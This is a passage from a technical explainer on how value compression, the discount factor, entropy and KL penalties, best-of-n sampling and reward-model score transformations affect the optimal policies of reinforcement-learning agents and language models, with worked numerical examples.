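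Ávila Pires and colleagues also combined the stock with a deep Q-network and trained a single agent that could finish games of Pong with various scores they specified in advance. The drawback is that the agent has to learn how to act for every combination of state and running total. Marthe and colleagues describe earlier algorithms of this kind as much more resource-intensive in practice.

### Compressing the stored values

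Most engineers who compress large numbers don't want a risk-averse agent. They want the original optimal policy, but with targets that a neural network can learn more easily. Pohlen and colleagues therefore keep the raw rewards and compress the action values with the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

It maps 30 to about 4.87, 40 to 5.80 and 200 to 15.18. The small linear term limits how steep the inverse function can become. Their transformed Bellman operator replaces each stored value Q(s, a) with

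E[h(r + γ maxₐ′ h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))]

Like the logarithmic update in the first section, the algorithm adds rewards on the ordinary scale, so they add up correctly along a route. Without discounting, the stored values on route A are h(10), h(20) and h(30), from the last step back to the first.

If nothing in the task is random, the optimal policy survives. The ordinary Bellman equation is then

Q⋆(s, a) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)

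Applying h to both sides gives

h(Q⋆(s, a)) = h(r + γ maxₐ′ h⁻¹(h(Q⋆(s′, a′))))

The stored values h(Q⋆) satisfy the transformed equation. Each transformed update is an ordinary update on a compressed scale, so the estimates converge to h(Q⋆) whenever ordinary ones converge to Q⋆. Because h is increasing, the best action in every state stays the same.

In a random task, the right-hand side of the ordinary equation is an average over next states. Applying h to both sides then gives h(E[…]), but the algorithm computes E[h(…)]. Jensen's inequality makes these different, so the proof fails at this step. In the two-route game, the stored values at the start are

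A: h(30) ≈ 4.87

B1: h(40) ≈ 5.80

B2: (1/5)h(200) + (4/5)h(0) ≈ 3.04

The value for B2 corresponds to only 14.2 points on the ordinary scale, so the agent takes A. The lucky reward would have to exceed about 438 for the agent to choose B2, compared with 150 under the real score.

### What the transformed values measure

For B2, the stored value equals the average of h applied to the total, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the agent gets a sure 100 points and a 1/5 chance of another 200, with no discounting. In either order, the total is 100 or 300, with an average of 140. If the gamble comes first, the transformed operator values the rewards at about 133 points. If the sure 100 points come first, it values them at about 114, because it compresses the gamble on its own before adding the 100. A task designer who moved a guaranteed reward from the end of a level to the beginning could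 therefore change what the agent chooses.

Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, point out that equations of this kind define the values, so the agent computes a different quantity from the ordinary return. In their example, only the next state's value v is compressed, to (v + 1)^γ − 1. One action leads to a state worth 1, and another leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise ends the episode. The second is worth twice as much on average. But at γ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, its average compressed value is about 0.13, compared with 0.41 for the first, so the agent chooses the safer first action.

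### A convergence bound far below the discount in use

Pohlen and colleagues also studied whether the transformed updates settle down in random tasks. An operator is certain to converge if it is a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed factor. For the transformed operator, they prove this when

γ < 1/(steepest slope of h × steepest slope of h⁻¹)

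The slope of h is at most 0.51, and the slope of h⁻¹ approaches 100 for very large values. The proof therefore needs

γ < 1/(0.51 × 100) ≈ 0.02

Pohlen and colleagues used γ = 0.999 for their agent. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover this value and leave the question to later work.

The bound is so low because it combines two extremes that rarely occur together. The slope of h is greatest near zero, and that of h⁻¹ is greatest for huge values. Both can matter in the same update only if a large loss cancels a large future value. If rewards and estimates are never negative, a direct calculation gives a much better result. Let v be the next state's value on the ordinary scale. An update multiplies a small difference between two stored estimates by at most

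γh′(γv)/h′(v) ≤ √γ

where h′ is the slope of h. At γ = 0.999 this factor is 0.9995, so the estimates do converge. But they converge to the transformed values, and in version B2 those values favour the wrong route.

In practice, the transformation helped. When Pohlen and colleagues removed it from their agent in a test on six Atari games, training remained stable but performance was significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also lowered overall performance. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) still used the transformation in *Agent57*, training with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. Their agent was the first to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. It learned 32 policies and chose among them by their raw, undiscounted scores in past episodes. This could reduce the damage from an unsuitable training objective, as long as at least one policy scored well.

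### Sticky actions

The original Atari console has almost no randomness, so these successes don't show that the transformation is safe in random tasks. In the traditional setup, the same actions from the same starting point produce the same game. Pohlen and colleagues varied the starting points for their evaluations, but this doesn't affect the proof if everything after the start is deterministic. A neural network that sees only the screen may still face some uncertainty, since two situations that look alike can lead to different results.

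Many newer experiments use sticky actions, a setting in which the emulator ignores the agent's new action with probability 25% and repeats the previous one. Suppose an agent can collect a sure 30 points or attempt a jump worth 45, and the jump fails if one crucial action is late. Without sticky actions, the jump always succeeds and has a stored value of h(45) ≈ 6.23, compared with 4.87 for the sure points. With sticky actions, the jump is still better on average, at 33.75 points, but its stored value falls to

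0.75 × h(45) ≈ 4.67

so the agent settles for 30. The deterministic guarantee therefore doesn't carry over from one version of the benchmark to the other, even when the game and the scoring are the same.

### Averaging on the original scale

Van Seijen and colleagues found a way to store compressed values without making the agent risk-averse. Their logarithmic Q-learning compresses non-negative values with

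f(x) = c·log(x + γᵏ) + d

where k controls how small a value the agent can still distinguish from zero, and c and d set the scale and starting point. The basic version of the method has the same fault as the transformed Bellman operator, because it averages random targets on the compressed scale. The full version splits each update into two steps, with separate step sizes.

In the first step, the algorithm expands the stored estimate to an ordinary value q and moves it a fraction β₁ of the way towards the target U:

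Û = q + β₁(U − q)

In the second, it compresses Û and moves the stored estimate a fraction β₂ of the way towards the result:

Q̃ ← Q̃ + β₂(f(Û) − Q̃)

When β₁ is small, Û stays close to q even if U is far from q. Because f is almost linear between q and Û, averaging on the compressed scale gives nearly the same result as averaging on the ordinary scale.

The last step of B2 shows the effect. For simplicity, let f(x) = log(x + 1), and let β₂ be very small. The target is 200 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, and the estimate settles near the following values:

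| β₁ | Estimated value of B2 | Best route according to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | A |
| 0.1 | 32.3 | B |
| 0.01 | 39.2 | B |
| Approaching 0 | 40 | B |

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to Q⋆, even in random tasks, if β₁ shrinks to zero and the product β₁β₂ meets the usual conditions for the step size in Q-learning. When they kept β₁ at 1 on a random version of their chain task, the error never came close to zero. For tasks with losses, they keep one set of compressed values for gains and another for the sizes of losses. The algorithm expands both and subtracts the second from the first before choosing an action.

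The paper's Atari agent, LogDQN, used sticky actions and a fixed β₁ of 0.1, so it didn't meet the condition that β₁ shrinks to zero. A fixed value leaves some bias against gambles, as the estimate of 32.3 shows. In the two-route game, that estimate is still high enough for the agent to choose B, but it wouldn't be if A were worth 35. The smaller β₁ is, the larger β₂ has to be to keep the same learning speed. LogDQN used a β₂ of 0.0025, so the product of β₁ and β₂ equalled the ordinary Deep Q-Network's step size of 0.00025.

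### DreamerV3 before and after publication

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, also uses logarithmic compression. Its two main functions are

symlog(x) = sign(x)·log(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x)·(exp(|x|) − 1)

and each is the inverse of the other. The critic, the network that estimates returns, doesn't output a single number. It assigns probabilities to a row of bins, each of which stands for a possible return, and the agent computes an average from these probabilities. The 2023 preprint and the 2025 journal article do this in a different order.

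In the preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, place 255 evenly spaced bins between −20 and 20 on the compressed scale. The agent first averages the bins and then expands the result:

value = symexp(p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …)

In the journal version, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, expand the bin positions first, which spaces them exponentially on the ordinary scale. The agent then averages the expanded positions:

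value = p₁·symexp(b₁) + p₂·symexp(b₂) + …

For B2, a well-trained critic gives a probability of 1/5 to a return of 200 and 4/5 to a return of 0. The preprint's formula takes the weighted average of log(201) and 0, which is 1.06, and converts it back to a value of 1.9. The published formula gives 40. A return that falls between two bins causes no error in the published version, because training splits the probability between the bins so that their weighted average equals the return.

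The published read-out therefore applies the inverse function before averaging and adds no risk aversion of its own. The compression still helps the network train, since the loss depends on the probabilities of the bins and not on the size of the returns. Hafner and colleagues recommend this method for noisy targets such as rewards and returns. Elsewhere in the agent, such as when reconstructing numerical observations, they train the network to predict a single compressed number.

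In the preprint version, the wrong order doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong action. DreamerV3 simulates up to 16 steps ahead and combines the predicted rewards with the critic's values, so part of its estimate for a nearby gamble comes from simulated outcomes. The critic's error matters more when the gamble lies beyond those 16 steps. A developer who reimplements DreamerV3 can check the order by giving the critic's read-out a probability of 1/5 for a return near 200 and 4/5 for 0, which should produce a value close to 40.

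## How does the choice of discount factor change what is optimal?

A lower discount factor shrinks late rewards more than early ones, so it can change which policy is optimal. In the two-route game, the routes are worth

A: 10(1 + γ + γ²)

B: 40γ⁴

| γ | Route A | Route B | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | A |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | A |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 32.6 | B |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 38.4 | B |
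| 1 | 30 | 40 | B |

Route B is better only if γ is above about 0.909. With a lower γ, a perfectly trained agent takes A and scores 30 instead of 40. Versions B1 and B2 give the same results because a reward's weight depends on when it arrives, not on its size or certainty.

The discounted return also equals the expected undiscounted score in a game that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the game has a 34% chance of stopping before route B gives any reward, so route B's 40 points have a discounted value of only 26. If one policy's expected running total is never lower than another's, that policy is at least as good for every γ, because its expected score is at least as high whenever the game stops. Route A's running total is higher than route B's until the last step, when route B's becomes higher, so the choice between them depends on γ.

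### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

Route B is optimal for every γ above 0.909, up to 1. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has at least one.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. For a fixed policy and starting state, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the state, so their returns cross at finitely many values of γ, the largest of which is below 1. Between that value and 1, the order of these policies never changes, so a policy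 that is optimal at one such γ is optimal at all of them.

In a game that always ends, Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise the undiscounted score, and they break ties in favour of earlier gains. For example, with any positive γ below 1, the maze robot that earns +1 for escaping gets a higher return by escaping sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this effect to shorten language models' reasoning. It proves that when γ is above some threshold, the optimal policy is the shortest on average among the most accurate policies. The threshold can be high. If one policy is always right after 400 steps and another is right 90% of the time after 100, the more accurate one has the higher return only if γ³⁰⁰ exceeds 0.9, which requires γ above 0.9996.

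As γ rises, the best policy can also switch back and forth. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent can take 1 point immediately, or wait one step for 6 points and then lose 8 on the next step. Waiting is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. They prove that a task can have any even number of such switches, at any chosen values of γ. For ordinary expected returns, the range of γ splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). A policy that is optimal at 0.9 and 0.99 may therefore not be optimal between or above those values.

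The same example includes an option worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which ties with the immediate point at γ = 3/4 and is worse at every other γ. An agent trained at 3/4 could choose it, even though the immediate point is optimal for every γ from 1/2 up. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor, which is 3/4 in this example, as the level above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal.

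*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows with explicit tasks that this level can be extremely close to 1. In a seven-state version of one task, with costs rewritten as rewards, the agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or lose 1 point to attempt a six-stage climb. Each stage succeeds with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. At the top, it earns 1 point per step forever. Reaching the top takes a million attempts on average, so climbing is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.999999. Each additional stage brings the threshold about ten times closer to 1. Randomness isn't essential, since the paper also gives deterministic tasks whose thresholds approach 1 faster than any power of the number of states.

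Allamigeon and colleagues also limit how close the threshold can be to 1. For any task with seven states, whole-number rewards from −1 to 1 and probabilities in tenths, they show that the threshold is at least 3.5 billionths below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound, the first to need no assumptions about the task's structure, guarantees a distance of only about 10⁻²⁷⁴ for the same tasks. Even the better bound is of little use for training, because the running time of common algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ).

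### How far ahead an Atari agent looks

Planning programs often convert γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note. An Atari agent that repeats each action for four frames makes 15 decisions per second, which gives the following horizons:

| γ | Horizon in steps | Horizon in playing time | Weight of a reward one minute away |
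|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25 | 1.7 seconds | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 seconds | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 67 seconds | 41% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11 minutes | 91% |

A reward's weight falls gradually with delay, to about 37% of its full value at the horizon and further beyond it. The horizon in seconds also depends on how often the agent acts. If it repeats each action for 16 frames, γ = 0.99 covers 27 seconds instead of 6.7. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed part of their unclipped agent's low score in Time Pilot to the short horizon at 0.99.

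### The metric gap under a time limit

Discounting can create a metric gap, which is the score lost by optimising an objective other than the evaluation metric. If the evaluation counts every reward until the game ends, a γ close enough to 1 closes this gap. But evaluations usually have a time limit. Van Seijen and colleagues cite the 2015 Deep Q-Network, whose published scores covered at most five minutes per game. With a limit, a higher γ can widen the gap. Suppose scoring in the two-route game stops after four steps. Route A still scores 30, but route B now scores nothing, so an agent with γ = 0.99 loses 30 points by taking B, while an agent with γ = 0.9 correctly takes A.

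Van Seijen and colleagues measured the gap in three small grid tasks, each scored over 12 steps. In one, the agent has to accept a small loss to reach a large reward later, and a high γ works best. In another, the agent can collect a small reward and a large one. With a high γ, the best policy collects the large one first, but this route is too long to reach both within 12 steps. With a low γ, the agent starts with the small one and gets both.

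The third task adds wind, which pushes the agent to the left 40% of the time whatever it does. The agent can take a short path past a harmful object or a longer, safer detour. An intermediate γ works best, but no γ gives fully optimal behavior, because the best action depends on how much time is left. A detour that makes sense with ten steps remaining may be pointless with three. The best policy for an endless discounted return needs only the current position, so it gives the same action in both cases. Including the remaining time in the state would let the agent distinguish them, but would also give it more states to learn about.

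Training episodes can have a time limit without changing the discounted objective. At the cut-off, the code should still add the estimated value of the next state to the target, as it would on any other step. If it treats the cut-off as the end of the game, the agent learns to expect no further reward in states where play would normally continue.

A low γ can also make the optimal policy harder to learn. In van Seijen and colleagues' 50-state chain, going left is optimal for every γ, so the metric gap is zero. Their learner found this policy at every γ they tried when it stored a separate value for each state, but when neighbouring states shared parameters, it failed below a certain γ. Multiplying the rewards by 100 made the differences between action values larger but didn't help, so the small size of those differences was not in itself the cause.

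They instead blame how much those differences vary across states. In a version of the chain with no randomness and a reward only at the left end, the advantage of going left shrinks by a factor of γ with every step away from the reward. At γ = 0.5, it is more than 10¹⁴ times larger at the left end than near the right, compared with about 1.6 times at γ = 0.99. An error too small to matter near the reward can therefore reverse the choice far from it. Their logarithmic method reduces this variation. In a search on six Atari games, it worked best with γ = 0.96, while the ordinary Deep Q-Network worked best with 0.99. They doubt that the lower value succeeded only because of a smaller metric gap.

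### Skiing and the cost of a long horizon

In the Atari game Skiing, the player has to pass through all the gates on a downhill run as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use it as their standard example of delayed consequences, because the only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time. If the agent misses a gate 40 seconds before the finish, the penalty arrives 600 decisions later, and discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces it to 0.24% of its full weight.

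Discounting can give a slower run a higher return than a faster one. Suppose the final reward is −T for a run of T decisions. Its discounted value is −Tγᵀ, which at γ = 0.99 is about −1.44 for a 40-second run and −0.11 for a 60-second run. The faster run has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9986. If rewards are clipped, the final reward becomes −1 for every run, and any γ below 1 favours finishing as late as possible.

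Agent57 chooses among policies that differ in their discount factor γ as well as in how much they explore, so it can use a different γ for different games. In Skiing, its selection algorithm quickly settled on a high γ. Skiing was still the last of the 57 games in which the agent passed the human benchmark, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, who developed the agent, explain that a high γ makes returns more variable, so the agent needs more data.

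R2D2, an earlier agent on which Agent57 builds, beat the human score in Skiing with γ = 0.9999 but became very unstable across the full set of games. Letting the selection algorithm vary only γ raised the number of games in which a version of R2D2 beat the human score from 52 to 54. In some games, including Gravitar and Crazy Climber, Agent57 began with low discount factors and moved to higher ones as it learned.

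### Ending the episode when the agent loses a life

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some training code ends the episode whenever the agent loses one. Hessel and colleagues describe this as setting γ to zero at that moment. The Q-learning target is then just the reward for that step, as at the end of a game. It leaves out any points the agent goes on to earn with its remaining lives, although those points still count towards the score.

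Without discounting, this is harmless if the remaining lives are worth the same whatever the agent did before dying, because every policy's return falls by the same amount. With discounting, it can correct a tendency to take too many risks. Suppose an agent has three lives and earns 1 point per step, and each life lasts 1000 steps. At the start, it can also grab 50 points at the cost of its first life:

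| Objective | Keep playing | Grab 50 and die | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3000 | 2050 | Keep playing |
| γ = 0.99, episode continues after death | 100 | 149 | Grab 50 |
| γ = 0.99, episode ends at death | 100 | 50 | Keep playing |

Losing a life shortens the game by 1000 steps, but those steps come off the end, where rewards have almost no weight at γ = 0.99. If the episode continues after a death, dying therefore barely lowers the discounted return. Ending the episode at each death makes the agent treat every life as its last, which here leads to the right choice.

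The same caution is harmful when progress carries over to the next life. Suppose the agent can attempt a crossing that kills it half the time. It would earn 1.8 points per step on the far side, and its later lives would start there. A successful crossing is worth 5400 points and a failed one leaves 2000, so an attempt averages 3700, compared with 3000 for staying put. If the episode ends at death, the attempt is worth 90 (half of 180), compared with 100 for staying, so the agent never tries. Hessel and colleagues ignored the number of lives in all their experiments.

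### A low discount factor as a guard against error

Distant rewards are often harder to estimate than near ones, so giving them less weight can raise the score when data are scarce. This helps only if the agent would otherwise overrate the distant reward. Suppose that in version B2 of the two-route game the 200 points come with probability 1/10, so that B is worth 20 and A is the right choice. An agent that tries B five times has a 41% chance of getting the 200 points at least once. With γ = 1, it then estimates B at 40 or more and wrongly chooses B. With γ = 0.9, it makes that mistake only if it gets the points at least twice, which happens 8% of the time. But if the true probability is 1/5, as in the original game, B is the right choice, and the lower γ reduces the agent's chance of choosing it from 67% to 26%.

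Jiang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans with the estimates. For fixed rewards, they count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and eventually includes almost every policy. A planner with a high γ therefore has more ways to fit accidents in the data. With γₑ for the discount factor used in evaluation, they prove that the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

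(γₑ − γ)R/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²)·√(log(2KN/δ)/(2n))

Here R is the largest reward, K the number of state–action pairs, N the number of possible optimal policies and n the number of samples per pair. Raising γ towards γₑ shrinks the first term, the loss from planning with the wrong discount, but increases the second, which comes from errors in the model. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best γ rises.

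The bound is too loose for choosing a value of γ. At γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, its first term is already 90R, while no policy can earn more than 100R. But experiments on 1000 random tasks with ten states confirmed the pattern that the best γ for planning could be below 0.99 and tended to rise with the amount of data. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari consider accurate models, where a shorter horizon saves only computation, and identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from shortening it.

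Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a similar effect occurs in agents that learn values without a model. The error that drives an ordinary value update can be rewritten as

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ)[(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)]

The right-hand side is an update with the full discount γₑ, slightly larger rewards and a smaller step size, plus a term that pulls V(s) towards zero. Lowering γ is therefore equivalent to penalizing large value estimates, a standard way to prevent overfitting. States that the agent rarely visits are penalized less.

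In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the task. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well as lowering γ in these worlds. On simulated robots judged by undiscounted return, γ values around 0.99 were best with 200,000 training steps, the most allowed, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps.

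Poor results at high γ may come partly from the objective itself, not only from estimation error. Hessel and colleagues trained an agent on a nine-state chain with a large reward at the right end, and found that values of γ between 0.5 and 0.9 gave the most reward per step. In this task, a step to the right near that end earns more than 1 and a step back costs 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 can profit from moving back and forth before it finishes.

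### Discounting in tasks that never end

Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that discounting is ill-founded for continuing tasks with function approximation, where the agent uses something like a neural network instead of a table. With a table, one policy can be the best from every state, but a limited network may have to accept a worse choice in one state to make a better one in another. The objective therefore has to specify how much each state matters.

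A natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. But these shares are the same one step later, so the weighted average J of the discounted values satisfies

J = (average reward per step) + γJ

and therefore

J = (average reward per step)/(1 − γ)

The discount factor γ now only rescales the objective. Policies rank by their average reward whatever the value of γ, so γ no longer creates a preference for earlier rewards.

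One reply is to weight the states by a fixed starting distribution, as in the definition of J(π) in the first section. This objective is well defined even for a limited network, and it depends on γ. But it favours the early steps of a task that has no end. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that in a finite task, when γ is above a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor, every policy that is optimal for the discounted return also maximises the average reward. They add that average reward is difficult to optimise directly, because a small change in the policy can change it abruptly. Their result assumes that the agent can use any policy, but *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* adapts the argument to show that a threshold also exists for a restricted, finite set of policies, though it may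 be too close to 1 to use.

Average reward can also be the wrong objective, as in the two-route game when each game is scored separately. Discounting doesn't solve this if the game restarts immediately and the return continues across games. Always taking A is then better than always taking B at every γ, because 10(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) is greater than 40γ⁴. B can be optimal only if the return stops at the end of each game.

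## Do normalised rewards and entropy or KL penalties keep the same optimum?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy of an agent that maximises only its expected return. But many agents maximise the return plus a bonus for acting randomly, or the return minus a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. Scaling the rewards then changes their weight relative to the bonus or penalty, which can change the optimal policy.

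### Entropy bonuses

The entropy of a policy measures how random its choice is:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Designers reward entropy so that the agent keeps exploring. In a single decision with action values Q(a) and an entropy weight τ (tau), the agent maximises

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) + τH(π)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires Q(a) − τ log π(a) to be the same for every action, so

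π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ)

The policy depends only on the ratio of Q to τ. In the two-route game with τ = 10, the odds of taking B are exp((40 − 30)/10) ≈ 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. If we divide all rewards by 10 and leave τ alone, the probability falls to 0.52, and the average score on the original scale falls from 37.3 to 35.2. Dividing τ by 10 as well restores the original policy.

The optimum now depends on how much better one action is than another, not just on which is better. Adding −4 to every reward makes the routes worth 18 and 20, so B is still better, but the gap shrinks from 10 to 2. At τ = 10, the best policy then takes B with probability 0.55.

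Potential-based shaping still preserves the optimal policy, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this for discounted sequential tasks, where an action's value includes future entropy bonuses. With fixed dynamics, two rewards lead to the same policy only if their expected values for each state and action differ by a shaping term. Most changes that preserve only the best action in each state therefore alter the optimal policy once there is an entropy bonus.

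This helps explain why Luo's A2C agent failed at Catch with rewards multiplied by 0.001. Its entropy weight was 0.01. At that weight, if the agent had to choose once between two actions whose rewards originally differed by one point, the best policy would take the better action only 52% of the time.

### KL penalties in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the prompt is the starting state and we can treat the whole response y as one action. The reward r(y) comes from an automatic checker or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers often penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training:

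KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The objective for one prompt is E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find its maximum, define

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) gives β log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting that into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π⋆. The optimum is therefore π⋆, the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy makes all actions equally likely.

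Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and β = 1. Different changes to the reward give the following optimal probabilities, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function:

| Reward used in training | Answer worth 0 | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| r | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| r + 3 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
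| r/2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| r/2, with β also halved | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| σ(r − 2) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| log σ(r − 2) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Adding 3 to every reward multiplies every weight by e³, and dividing by Z cancels this factor. The constant can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z. It doesn't cause the problems that constants cause in episodic tasks, as long as the model receives it once per response rather than once per token.

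Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, and here it changes which answer is most likely. The two squashing functions preserve the order of the rewards but change the gaps between them, so they give different optima.

A scale factor that varies between prompts acts as a separate β for each prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use this to analyse pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They prove that maximising pass@k with a KL penalty has the same optimum as ordinary training with each prompt's reward multiplied by

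k(1 − p⋆)ᵏ⁻¹

where p⋆ is the success rate at the optimum. Take k = 4 and β = 0.5. If the reference model solves a prompt 1% of the time, the multiplier is about 1.7, and the optimal success rate is 24%, compared with 7% in ordinary training. If it solves a prompt 90% of the time, the multiplier is about 0.004, and the rate stays at 90% instead of rising to 98.5%.

### Best-of-n depends only on the ranking

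Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest reward. In the three-answer example with n = 4, the probability that at least one sample is the best answer, and so that the program returns it, is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. The program returns the middle answer with probability 0.53 and the worst with probability 0.13. These probabilities are the same for every reward in the table because every row ranks the answers in the same order.

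Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-n doesn't produce the KL-regularised optimum. For three answers with equally spaced rewards, the optimum's exp(r/β) weighting raises the odds by the same factor at each step up in reward. Best-of-4 raises the odds of the middle answer against the worst about eightfold, but the odds of the best against the middle only about twofold, so no β reproduces this pattern.

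Amini and colleagues also train a model to imitate best-of-n, with an objective that stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the rewards. They compared their method with three other fine-tuning methods on writing positive film reviews. Some settings were not beaten by any other on both reward and closeness to the reference model, and half of those came from their method.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that no strictly increasing recalibration of the scores changes the true quality of the chosen answers. This is a drawback of insensitivity to scale, because squashing the scores won't help if a reward model ranks a flawed answer first. Clipping can change the result, but only by creating ties.

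Transformations do matter when a program adds several scores before ranking. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. One response beats a reference response with probability 0.9 on each measure, and another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards are log-odds, and their sums are equal for the two responses. Summing the log of each probability instead ranks the responses by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.81 for the first and about 0.45 for the second, so the balanced response wins. In their experiments, this kind of sum improved both best-of-n and KL-regularised training.

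### Transforming reward-model scores on purpose

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect this probability, so the data determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant. This constant doesn't affect the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but it does change the output of a squashing function applied to the reward.

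Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a reference reward for each prompt before squashing:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

This formula comes from defining a response as good if a person would prefer it to the reference response. Training on the log of the probability that a response is good makes the KL optimum proportional to π_ref(y) × P(good)^(1/β). At β = 1, raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies a response's weight by about 1.01. Training on raw rewards would multiply it by about 10, even though people would hardly notice the improvement and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

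They tested this on a small PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, the reference reward was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's responses to each prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every level of KL divergence, according to two separate evaluator models. It also reduced shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference reward alone made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts, and squashing alone made results worse.

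The transformation is meant to change the optimum of the training objective. This can be an improvement because the reward model's score only approximates what people want.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared more transformations, using PPO to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for response length, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark:

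| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Minus the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled from the running minimum and maximum to the range 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

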